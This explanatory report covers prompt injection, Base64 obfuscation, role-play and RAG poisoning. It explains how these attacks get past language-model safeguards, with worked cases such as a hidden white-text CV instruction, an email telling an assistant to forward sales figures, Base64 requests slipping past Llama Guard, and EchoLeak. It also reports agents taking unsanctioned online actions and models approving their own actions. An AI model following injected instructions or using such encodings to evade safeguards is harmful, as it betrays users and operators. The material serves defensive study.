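# Prompt injection, Base64 obfuscation, role-play and RAG poisoning: how they get past language-model safeguards, and how much layered safeguards help

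## What restricts a language model, and what does it mean to get past the restrictions?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it to predict what comes next across a very large body of writing, then trains it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many email, search and coding tools that read documents and act on their contents. Some restrictions on these products concern content. For example, the model should not help someone make a weapon. Others concern whose instructions the model follows. When it receives text from a company, a customer and a web page, it should not take orders from the web page. People have been getting past both kinds of restriction since at least 2022, often using only a carefully worded sentence.

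### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, chat models continue a sequence of tokens, just as other language models do. So the surrounding software has to represent a conversation, with its turns and speakers, as a single string.

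OpenAI (2025) published the layout that its gpt-oss models expect, including an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The conversation is stored as one string, with special markers showing where each message starts and whose it is. These markers are tokens from the same numbered vocabulary as ordinary words. The string opens with a system message that gives the model's identity and the date. Next comes a developer message containing the operator's standing instructions, which most people call the system prompt, and a list of available tools. The user's question follows. The model then writes a line of reasoning and a request to the weather tool. The software runs the tool and adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the string under the tool's name, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's next turn. It then sends the whole string back to the model, which continues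 from the end.

The speakers have ranks, which in OpenAI's layout run from the system message down through the developer, the user and the assistant to the output of tools. According to Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the model should use text from a tool but never obey it. But the model only learned this ranking in training. Before a computer opens a protected file, code checks the person's permissions and applies the same rule every time. A language model has no such check between parts of its input, and Ye and colleagues found that it often judges who is speaking by how a passage sounds instead of by its marker. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'".

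### Where the restrictions sit

Refusal training builds a restriction into the model itself. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and the model keeps that tendency in every product that uses it. In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts begun in 2022, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that resists harmful requests even without a system prompt. But the training can cover some of a model's output less well than the rest. OpenAI warns developers that the reasoning gpt-oss writes before its answer did not get the same safety training as the answer, and tells them not to show that reasoning to users.

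The easiest place to put a rule is the system prompt, which anyone who builds a product can write. In 2023, many of the limits on ChatGPT's image generator came from its system prompt. A rule in a prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it, as OpenAI acknowledges for output formats. Asking for a fixed format in the prompt only influences the model, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to enforce the format in code while the model generates.

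Filters are separate from the model and check its inputs or outputs. Many are themselves models, called guard models, that only classify text as allowed or not allowed. Because filters are separate, whoever runs the system can remove them without changing the rest of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, removes developers' filters when it tests how well models can hack.

Ordinary code enforces the limits on a model's tools. An assistant with no function for sending email cannot send any, however thoroughly someone has misled it, which is why David C wants designers to rely most on this kind of safeguard. It can still fail if the rule in the code is wrong. Anthropic lets Claude's page-fetching tool open only addresses that the user typed or that a search returned, but it used to make an exception for links inside pages already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described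 how a researcher had used that exception to extract a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic has since removed it.

In this report, a model gets past its restrictions, or escapes them, when it does something that its training, its operator's instructions or its filters should have prevented. In computer security, "escape" also means a program getting out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the rest of the machine or the network. A model can escape its restrictions without escaping a sandbox. A chatbot that someone has talked into a forbidden answer, for example, is still running in the same place. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found 19 instances of AI agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test runs, and stated that no sandbox escape was involved because it had deliberately given the agents internet access.

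### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or user's. People often confuse the two, and Willison wrote a post in March 2024 to distinguish them. By Willison's test, an attack can be prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

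In a direct injection, the person using the model types the injected instruction. For example, an app might translate text into French by adding whatever the user types to the end of a one-line instruction. If the user types a request for a pirate poem, the model may well write the poem instead of translating the request, which harms nobody. In an indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives in something the model reads. If an assistant reads its owner's email, a stranger can send a message telling it to find the latest sales figures and forward them. The owner, who only wanted a summary of the inbox, never wrote that instruction and may never see it.

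| | Who writes the text | Whose rules it overrides | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The model's developer | Third parties, or the developer's reputation |
| Direct injection | The user | The operator of the application | The operator |
| Indirect injection | An outsider | The user and the operator | The user |

Willison considered prompt injection much more serious than jailbreaking. In Willison's view, a jailbreak usually led only to an embarrassing screenshot. At worst it could give real help with a crime, but Willison had heard of no example and argued that determined criminals had other sources anyway. That last argument still works for instructions that are also in a library, but it is much less convincing now that some models can do things few people can do.

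Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. A user who overrides safety rules that an operator put in the system prompt has arguably done both. Definitions also differ. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as prompt injection only if it imitates a higher-ranking speaker. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, file all jailbreaking under prompt injection. That grouping is defensible because both attacks work through crafted input, but it causes trouble when someone buys a defence. A detector trained on jailbreaks looks for forbidden subjects, and it would find none in an injected request to forward some sales figures, where the only problem is who wrote the request.

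Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, made the definition exact. An application has an instruction $s$ and some data $x$. It joins them end to end and sends the result to the model $f$, which returns

$$f(s \oplus x),$$

where $\oplus$ means nothing more than joining two strings. In an attack, the data become $\tilde{x}$, and the model carries out a task of the attacker's choosing in place of the one in $s$. The attacker touches neither the instruction nor the model. Their running example is a hiring manager who has a model check whether each applicant has three years' experience with a certain programming tool, yes or no. An applicant adds a line to the CV in white letters on a white background. The manager cannot see it, but the software that extracts the text can, and the model answers yes.

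### Where the terms come from

The attack is slightly older than its name. On 3 May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, reported to OpenAI that text inside an input could take over GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, while it was classifying text. He called this command injection. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), and Preamble kept the matter private until 22 September. On 13 May, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that post with the first use of the term.

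Willison's post of 12 September 2022 popularized the name "prompt injection". A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown on Twitter that text submitted for translation could override the instruction to translate it. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) takes credit for naming the attack but not for discovering it.

In all these early cases, the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, where the attacker need not be the user. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page its user had open, and against tools that complete program code. They argued that a model that reads retrieved text is much like a computer that runs code from strangers.

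The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a careless program pastes a visitor's text into a database command written in SQL, a visitor can type SQL and have it executed. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 had concluded that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with models as they are now built. David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection has become dangerous because it leads experienced web engineers to expect a similar fix. On this view, a better comparison is the "confused deputy", a program that holds privileges and can be made to use them for someone who lacks them. Designers can then reduce the chance of an attack and limit the damage without counting on a complete fix.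 This is a judgement about how today's models work, and nobody has proved that a model with a firm boundary between instructions and data is impossible.

### Counting successes and mistakes

Claims about safeguards are usually stated as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. The false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks, is also needed because a filter that blocks everything has an ASR of zero but is useless.

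Suppose a company runs 200 attacks against its assistant and 120 succeed, an attack success rate (ASR) of 60 percent. It adds a filter and repeats the test, and 30 succeed, or 15 percent. The filter also blocks 20 out of 1,000 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 2 percent. Attacks are much rarer in real traffic. Out of 100,000 requests a day, say 100 are attacks of the kind in the test. The filter cuts the number that succeed from 60 to 15, but it also blocks 1,998 harmless requests. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a successful attack does, which neither rate measures. When Liu and colleagues tested the detectors of 2023, one did well in some cases but missed a large share of attacks in many others. The rest missed many attacks, raised many false alarms, or did both.

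An ASR also depends on what the testers count as success. Injection tests can often check for a specific event. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues counted an attack on an agent as successful only if the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. In jailbreak tests, a person or another model has to judge whether the answer was really harmful, so the ASR varies with how lenient the judge is.

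An attack that never succeeds in a test may still have a success rate above zero. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent, Claude Code, in July 2026. Willison reports that none of the 720 indirect injection attempts, drawn from 72 scenarios, succeeded against three Claude models with the agent's automatic action checks switched on. If the attempts had been independent, the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) would still allow a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. Repeated attempts at the same 72 scenarios are not independent, so the margin of error is wider.

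### Four routes

Four well-documented routes past the restrictions are prompt injection, Base64 obfuscation, role-play and RAG poisoning. In Base64 obfuscation, someone rewrites a request in Base64, a standard encoding that represents any data with 64 ordinary characters, so that the text looks like gibberish but the model can still recover the meaning. In role-play, the user sets up a fiction or a character and makes the forbidden request within it. RAG poisoning targets retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents from a store and gives them to the model along with the question. An attacker plants a document there that changes the model's answers or behaviour.

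The last of these can happen without an attacker. In June 2024 a developer built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation for one of Willison's software projects and asked it about the meaning of life. The search retrieved a passage from the release notes as the closest match to the question. That passage contained a sample prompt instructing a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil, and the model followed the instruction and replied as one.

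## How does prompt injection make a model obey the wrong party?

Suppose a language teacher gives a model a worksheet and asks it to translate the worksheet into French. One line reads "Write four sentences about your weekend." The right output is that line in French. If the model writes four sentences about a weekend, it has followed the worksheet's instruction instead of the teacher's. Four sentences would have been right if the teacher had typed the same words as a request, so the model can't decide from the wording alone. It has to work out whose words they are and what the teacher wants done with them.

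### From one string to one decision

Once the software has joined the request and the worksheet into one string of tokens, the model uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The table has one entry per token, so "write" gets the same numbers whether it comes from the teacher or the worksheet. The numbers then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier positions in the string into each position, giving some earlier positions more weight than others. The model then uses the numbers at the last position to pick the next token.

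Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write what such a position gathers as a sum of two parts:

$$\tilde{h} = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_j W h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_j W h_j$$

$T$ is the set of trusted positions (the teacher's request), $U$ the untrusted ones (the worksheet), $h_j$ the numbers at position $j$, $\alpha_j$ the weight on that position, and $W$ a matrix the model learned in training. Both parts go through the same $W$ and end up in the same total. The model cannot set the untrusted weights to zero, because then it could not translate the worksheet.

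Role tags, which mark the source of each message, are also processed as tokens. Outsiders usually cannot forge them, because the provider's software inserts the real tags and, as Ye and colleagues explain, can break a user's imitation into ordinary characters. But how much a real tag affects the output depends on the model's training.

Nobody designed role tags as a security system. In 2020, GPT-3 might continue the question "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", so people typed speaker labels into their prompts to get an answer. ChatGPT turned these labels into fixed tags in 2022. The tool tag was first used for the results of simple functions, but it now marks nearly everything an agent reads from the outside world.

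The tags also don't always show how much authority a text has. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarize several vendors' documents as a scale of authority much like OpenAI's. Neither tool outputs nor text quoted in a user's message have any authority on this scale. If the teacher pastes the worksheet into the chat, it sits under the user's tag but has no authority. Conversely, some tool outputs should be obeyed. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a system whose rules require the assistant to follow an authenticated permission checker. The checker's answer arrives as tool output, but the assistant should obey it because the system's rules have higher authority. A document that merely claims to contain an authoritative decision gains no authority from that claim.

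### How models tell who is speaking

To find out what cues models use to identify who is speaking, Ye and colleagues built probes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a model at a given token, in this case to estimate which role tag the token is under. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary web text that belonged to no speaker, wrapping the same passages in each of five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the words were identical, the probe could learn only the tags' effect. In real conversations, text under the user's tag also sounds like a user, so a probe could have scored well by picking up the style and ignoring the tag.

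They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening between a user and gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85 percent probability of being reasoning, compared with 3 percent for the user's text and 5 percent for the final answers. The figure for the reasoning was still 83 percent with every tag removed, though it should have fallen sharply. With the whole conversation under the user's tag, it was 85 percent, and the probability that the same passage came from the user was 2 percent. Something in the text itself was having the same effect inside the model as the tag. The obvious candidate is style, since a model's reasoning is written in a recognizable way.

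The case closest to prompt injection is text that sounds like a user but arrives from a tool. Ye and colleagues sampled 200 real conversations and moved the users' messages under the tool tag in four open models. The probability of "user" stayed between 76 and 88 percent, when it would have dropped to about zero if the tag determined the role. The probability of "tool" never passed 20 percent. The researchers call this role confusion, and compare it to guessing a stranger's profession from clothes and speech without checking identification. Such guesses are usually right, which is presumably why models learn to make them, but they fail when an attacker deliberately writes like a user.

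Position matters as well as style. In long system prompts, later text registered less and less as system text, and inserting more system tags did not help. This may explain an older finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. Role confusion can also happen without an attacker. Claude models have been known to write text that sounds like a user's command and then treat it as one in a later turn. An agent could therefore approve its own action when a person was supposed to approve it.

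Role confusion matters for security because it went along with obedience in experiments by Ye and colleagues. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarize a web page that contained a command to send a private file to a stranger. The researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. Before the agent generated any tokens, they measured how strongly it registered the command as the user's. The agent obeyed 2 percent of the time when that measure was lowest and 70 percent when it was highest.

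The evidence from Ye and colleagues comes from four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and shows that they are bad at telling their privileged text from untrusted input. Willison (2026) went further than this evidence in reading the study as confirmation that models cannot tell the two apart. The best closed models of mid-2026 mostly withstood the attack designed for the study. Ye and colleagues suspect that those models had learned to distrust odd-sounding reasoning, including their own, but had not become better at telling where text came from.

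### Cause or symptom

A reading can predict obedience without causing it. Owain Mogford, a professional tester of AI security, compares the reading to a thermometer, which shows who is ill, though cooling it cures nobody. Mogford repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on one consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. The next step was to change the model's internal state directly, without changing the text. If role confusion causes obedience, lowering the reading this way should make attacks fail.

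Pushing the model's internal state along the directions that the probe reads barely changed its compliance. Pushing along a direction that Mogford had built specifically to change compliance also had little effect, so the method was too weak to show whether what the probe reads causes compliance. Replacing the internal state for a whole passage stopped many of the attacks, but so did a random disturbance of the same size. Two other results suggested that the probe reads a signal that accompanies successful attacks without causing them. About 95 percent of the internal difference between the more and less successful versions of an attack lay outside those directions, and the probe stopped predicting success once the style was held fixed. These results come from 16 test requests on one model, and Mogford declined to draw a conclusion from them.

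One of the paper's authors replied under Mogford's post that the probe measures role confusion only through its downstream effects, and that nobody has found the internal variable itself. The causal claim rests on the design of the web-page experiment. The command never changed, so any hidden factor that changed both the probe's reading and the model's obedience would have to be the perceived speaker, or part of it. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the surrounding text affected obedience only through the perceived speaker. Some of that text may also have made the command more prominent in a long page. Role confusion is probably one of several causes, and its share is unknown.

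Newer models show the same association. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to two open models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and ran 2,000 injections on each. Their probe measured how far the injected text registered as the system's rather than the user's. They calculated the chance that a random injection scores higher on the probe than a random harmless input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen, it was 0.82 for injections that succeeded and 0.63 for those that failed. On Gemma, the gap was much smaller, 0.80 against 0.76. These results support the original finding, but the study is not an exact replication because it adapted the probe.

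Among the other kinds of reading they tested, a detector trained only to detect whether an injection is present did worse on successful attacks than on failed ones (0.64 against 0.90 on Qwen), which makes sense if a blatant injection is easy both to notice and to reject. The best indicator of success on both models was how far attention, given by the weights $\alpha_j$ in the sum above, had moved away from the trusted instruction.

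A model can detect an injection and follow it anyway. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In 47 percent of the 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection, the model's output explicitly stated the risk, but the model did nothing to defend against it. Those failures are hard to attribute to a mistake about who was speaking.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network and found the gap between registering and acting. They gave two small models the same harmless command, such as a sum to calculate, either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarize. A probe distinguished the two with a score of about 0.92 on the same scale, even when quotation marks were misleading. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51, which is about chance.

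This result is compatible with role confusion because the tests differ. In these prompts, everything was in the user's own message, the user stated what to do with the command, and no outsider was imitating anyone. Models seem able to follow a plain statement of what a text is for, yet still give too little weight to a role tag when the text's style suggests a different role.

Yu and colleagues then overwrote the part of one model's internal state that separates instructions from data, to see whether its choice of tool would change. The choice never changed when they did this at layers up to 16, although the distinction was already readable there. It changed in 82 to 98 percent of cases when they did it between layers 18 and 22. A signal that is readable at a given layer therefore doesn't necessarily control the model's behavior at that layer.

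### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prepared statements, also called parameterized queries, prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Consider a library's website that lets visitors search by author. The program first sends the command "find the books whose author is *blank*". The database interprets the command before it receives the visitor's text, then uses that text only as the value for the blank. If a visitor types a command to delete the catalogue, the database searches for an author with that name and finds none.

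This works because a database executes instructions but only stores or compares data. A language model has no separate stage for reading the instructions before it sees the data. It also has to use the same machinery to understand the teacher's request and the worksheet, including the worksheet's commands. A barrier that kept the worksheet from influencing the model would also keep the model from translating it.

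David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, took essentially this position in December 2025. Researchers are trying to detect injections, to train models to prioritize instructions over instruction-like data, and to mark which text is data. David C argues that all three approaches try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be mitigated the way SQL injection has been. An ordinary confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its privileges, can be fixed, but a language model is "inherently confusable". David C advises designers to limit the damage, to be wary of any product that claims to stop the attack, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

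David C's worry comes partly from the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases. It took a decade of leaks before safer defaults made it rare. Developers are now adding language models to most applications in much the same way. His position is no longer unusual. Damianakis and Psounis wrote in October 2026 that the field broadly regards prompt injection as something to contain rather than solve, and that OpenAI has publicly taken the same view.

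Pant and colleagues tried to turn the argument into a theorem. Suppose a perfect observer sees the numbers at one position and has to guess whether they came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of numbers are. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.9 the observer is wrong 5 percent of the time, and only at 1 is the error zero. From this and two further steps they conclude that nothing inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect protection.

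The theorem is narrower than it sounds. The overlap is certain in the embedding table, because "write" has one entry there, but Pant and colleagues assume it without proof in the deeper layers, where context has changed the numbers. Their definition of protection is also odd. It requires that decisions such as whether to use a tool stay the same when an outsider puts the same message in a different form, so a model that obeyed every injected command, however phrased, would meet it. The proof also excludes any system in which something outside the model decides which actions to allow.

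### How far a learned ranking answers the point

But models learn many distinctions that nobody built into them, and they may be able to learn this one too. Developers train models on conflicts between sources. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks instruction sources in five levels, from the platform down to data and tool outputs. The model must follow both instructions if they are compatible, and the one from the higher level if they conflict.

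Taken literally, that last clause allows the model to follow the worksheet's instruction, because a request for four sentences does not conflict with a request for a translation, and a model could do both. Many injections similarly add a task without contradicting the original one, such as an instruction to forward some sales figures when the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A ranking determines which instruction to follow when two conflict, but a model should not follow instructions in web pages and emails at all unless someone with authority has said that it may.

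The training has an effect. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) tested ten models with identical instructions in different places. When the instructions were in the system message, the models followed them 50 percent of the time in one group and 57 percent in the other. When they were in the tool channel, the figure was about 41 percent for both groups. This difference of 9 to 16 points is in the intended direction, but it is much smaller than it would be if the models treated text from a tool as having no authority.

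Further training helps some models far more than others. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) had two small models identify the language of a text, then added a lower-ranking instruction that contradicted the task. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 95.8 to 4.5, and training on the instruction ranking brought it back to 70.7. Llama3.1-8B's score fell from 100 to 0.6 and recovered only to 15.2.

Models sometimes even defer more to a tool than to the user, which reverses the intended ranking. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) suggests that this happens because, in training, a search result or a program's output is typically a better guide to the facts than the user is. A model that has learned to trust tools for facts may then have trouble learning to ignore instructions in their output.

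A good score also doesn't show how a model resists injections. Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that recognizes that the text came from a web page and one that has memorized what attacks look like. Only the first would resist an attack phrased in a new way. A model that has learned to treat requests to upload files as attacks will also do so when the requests come from its user. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on memorizing. Their probes support this for the models they tested, though the attention results above suggest that resistance involves more than these two mechanisms.

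Some researchers want to change the input. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes ASIDE, a method in which the application declares which tokens are data and the software rotates their embeddings by a fixed amount. The word "write" is then represented by different numbers depending on where it came from, and an outsider cannot undo the rotation by choosing different words. This removes the one overlap that Pant and colleagues could be certain of. But the later layers still mix the tokens together, and the model still has to learn from examples what the rotation means. Red Hat calls the technique promising but not yet perfect.

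Models do distinguish between instructions and data, and training sharpens that distinction, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep the two separate on every input. A prepared statement in SQL does guarantee this, even for inputs nobody has thought of yet.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's emails, chats and documents. In January 2025, according to Willison (2025), the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about a prompt injection vulnerability in Copilot, which Aim named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider could have made Copilot disclose internal data such as chat histories and documents without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that customers had nothing to install and that there was no evidence of the flaw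 being used in a real attack.

The public record of EchoLeak, as GCVE (2025) reproduces it, dates from 11 June 2025. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The record lists EchoLeak under a general category for injection flaws, whose title refers to a failure to neutralize "special elements". That fits SQL injection, where attackers rely on characters that have a special meaning to the database, but an instruction in plain English contains no such characters to neutralize.

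The Copilot flaw was critical because Copilot combined a stranger's text with access to private files, so Microsoft could repair it without solving prompt injection. David C relays a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the company's files than the stranger has. But it also couldn't check a supplier's quote against the company's budget, which is the sort of job people buy these assistants for.

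## Why could Base64 get past safety training, and does it still?

In prompt injection, the model mistakes who wrote the text it is reading. A Base64 request is usually clearly from the user, and the encoding changes only its form. If a model refuses a question in plain English but answers it in Base64, the refusal depended on the question's form.

### Three bytes, four characters

Computers store text as bytes, groups of eight bits (zeros and ones). Some systems, such as early email, could reliably carry only plain text, so an image sent through them might arrive damaged. Base64 avoids this by rewriting any data in 64 characters that nearly every system passes on unchanged: uppercase and lowercase letters, digits, + and /. The GNU *base64* manual page describes this alphabet as "very resistant to mangling during transit".

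Each of the 64 characters stands for six bits, since $2^6 = 64$. Three bytes, or 24 bits, therefore become four characters, which makes the encoded text about a third longer than the original.

Take the word "hello". Computers store h, e and l as the numbers 104, 101 and 108, or in bits:

$$01101000\;\;01100101\;\;01101100$$

Cutting the same 24 bits into sixes gives

$$011010\;\;000110\;\;010101\;\;101100$$

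which are the numbers 26, 6, 21 and 44. Base64 counts its alphabet from 0, starting with the capitals, so these numbers stand for a, G, V and s. The remaining letters, l and o, have only 16 bits between them. The encoder adds two zeros to make 18, which gives b, G and 8, and then writes an equals sign to complete the group of four. "Hello" in small letters is therefore "aGVsbG8=".

Base64 is a public standard for encoding data as text, and GNU's *basenc*, a free command-line tool, reverses it with a single option. Encrypted text should be unreadable to anyone without the key, but Base64 has no key, so it hides a text only from readers who can't decode it or don't try.

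### What safety training did not cover

Language models learned Base64 without anyone deliberately teaching them. The likely reason, according to the blog post *LLMs Understand Base64*, is that web pages contain plenty of it, and a model that predicts missing pieces of web pages does better if it can work out what the encoded parts mean.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argued that pretraining gives a model many abilities that safety training doesn't cover, and that safety training probably included no requests as unnatural as Base64. The model's ability to follow instructions carries over to encoded text, but its training to refuse harmful ones doesn't, which the paper called mismatched generalization. The same explanation applies to other ciphers and, to some extent, to requests translated into languages that safety training neglected.

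The researchers tested three models with 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's own safety testing of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's. Developers had used examples like these to guide safety training, so the models should have been good at refusing them. The researchers sorted the responses by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear responses. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests in plain English and 11 in Base64, while Claude v1.3 answered none in plain English and 12 in Base64. Those Base64 results are for the most successful of four variants. With each of the other three, GPT-4 answered at most five requests and Claude at most one. So even in 2023, Base64 on its own was an unreliable way past safety training.

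The third model, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered only one request in Base64, but this seems to reflect limited ability rather than effective safety training. About 91 percent of its responses were unclear, and it couldn't handle a harmless request in Base64 either. Wei and colleagues concluded that some weaknesses appear only once a model is capable enough, and that making models bigger would not remove them. For example, GPT-4 could not yet reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but they expected that a successor might.

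The GPT-3.5 result is good evidence that an encoding can get a harmful answer only from a model that can read it. The other half of the explanation, that safety training contained nothing similar, is plausible, but Wei and colleagues could confirm it only indirectly because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data.

### Filters that cannot read what the model can

Base64 can get past a separate filter for a simpler reason. The filter may see only gibberish where the model sees a request.

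*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, blocked 81.64 percent of harmful requests in plain English but only 2.55 percent of the same requests in Base64. Llama Guard probably couldn't decode the Base64, so it would have processed the requests as meaningless characters, which break no rule. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that is also from the Llama 3 family and has the same 8 billion parameters, cannot decode Base64.

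A list of encoded banned words wouldn't solve this, because Base64 encodes text in groups of three bytes, and a word's encoding depends on where it falls in those groups. For example, "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=", but with a space in front it becomes "IGhlbGxv".

Another option is to flag any text that doesn't look like natural language. A perplexity filter does this by measuring how poorly a small language model predicts the text, and encoded text is very hard to predict. But the filter doesn't assess what the text means. Yang and colleagues tested one with a threshold meant to keep false positives within 1 percent, yet it blocked 26.75 percent of their harmless requests, all of which were in plain English.

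Wei and colleagues argued that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which is expensive if it means running a second large model on every message. But a safeguard that can't read Base64 can use an ordinary program to decode it, and such programs have existed for decades.

### Decoding before classifying

DecipherGuard, which Yang and colleagues developed with the toll-road company Transurban, runs such a program before Llama Guard. The program first tries to decode the input as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the text is in Zulu and, if so, translates it. Otherwise it tries every shift of the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and looks for a version that reads as English. Llama Guard then classifies the result. The researchers also gave Llama Guard some extra training on jailbreaks.

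They started with 1,879 harmful requests and disguised each one in ten ways, including the encodings and translations above. They used a tenth of the resulting 18,790 requests for the extra training, another tenth to check it, and the rest for the test. The share of requests blocked rose from 2.55 to 98.74 percent for Base64, from 4.84 to 84.91 percent for the Caesar cipher, and from 32.73 to 76.33 percent for Zulu.

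Decoding probably accounts for most of the gain on Base64 but not all of it. Llama Guard missed about 18 percent of the harmful requests even in plain English, so perfect decoding should have brought it to around 82 percent. The extra training presumably did the rest. Across all ten disguises, it mattered more than decoding:

| | Disguised harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.65% |
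| With decoding | 76.23% |
| With extra training | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

The trained guard had an advantage it would not have in use, because the same 1,879 requests appeared in training and testing in different disguises. It may therefore have learned to recognize some of the requests themselves. Yang and colleagues also never tested the guard on a disguise left out of its training, and they describe its performance against unfamiliar or adaptive disguises as unknown.

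DecipherGuard wrongly flagged 1.12 percent of harmless requests, or about 22 of 2,000, against 0.13 percent for Llama Guard alone. Those 2,000 requests were all in plain English, so the test doesn't show how often DecipherGuard would flag programmers who paste Base64 into a chat for ordinary reasons. The test also had no chat model behind the filter. A model might have refused or failed to read a request that got through, so the rise from 2.55 to 98.74 percent doesn't mean that attack success would fall by the same amount.

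Developers can also train a guard on disguised text. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, did this for Russian and English, using disguises such as transliteration and typing on the wrong keyboard layout. They disguised harmless examples as well as harmful ones so that the guard would not learn to treat all odd text as harmful. On their own Russian test set, the guard still wrongly blocked 13 percent of disguised harmless requests, compared with 1.6 percent of undisguised ones, and missed 13 percent of disguised harmful requests.

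The chat model can decode messages too. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o1 model to reason about safety rules before answering. OpenAI generated example answers with the relevant rules in the prompts, then removed the rules and trained the model on the examples, so that it learned both the rules and how to apply them. Reinforcement learning then improved its use of the rules. In a published example, a user asks in ROT13 for help hiding payments from the police. The model decodes the message in its reasoning, identifies the attempted trick, checks the policy and refuses.

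The ability that Wei and colleagues had expected did arrive, but in this example it helped the safeguard. Once the model has written out the request in plain language, the request is in a form that its safety training covers. One example picked by the developer is weak evidence of how often this works, but OpenAI also reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests.

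### Encoding as a label for untrusted text

Defenders have also used Base64 against prompt injection. The application encodes a web page or email before giving it to the model and leaves the user's request in plain language. The model can still read the encoded text, but it is much less likely to follow instructions in it.

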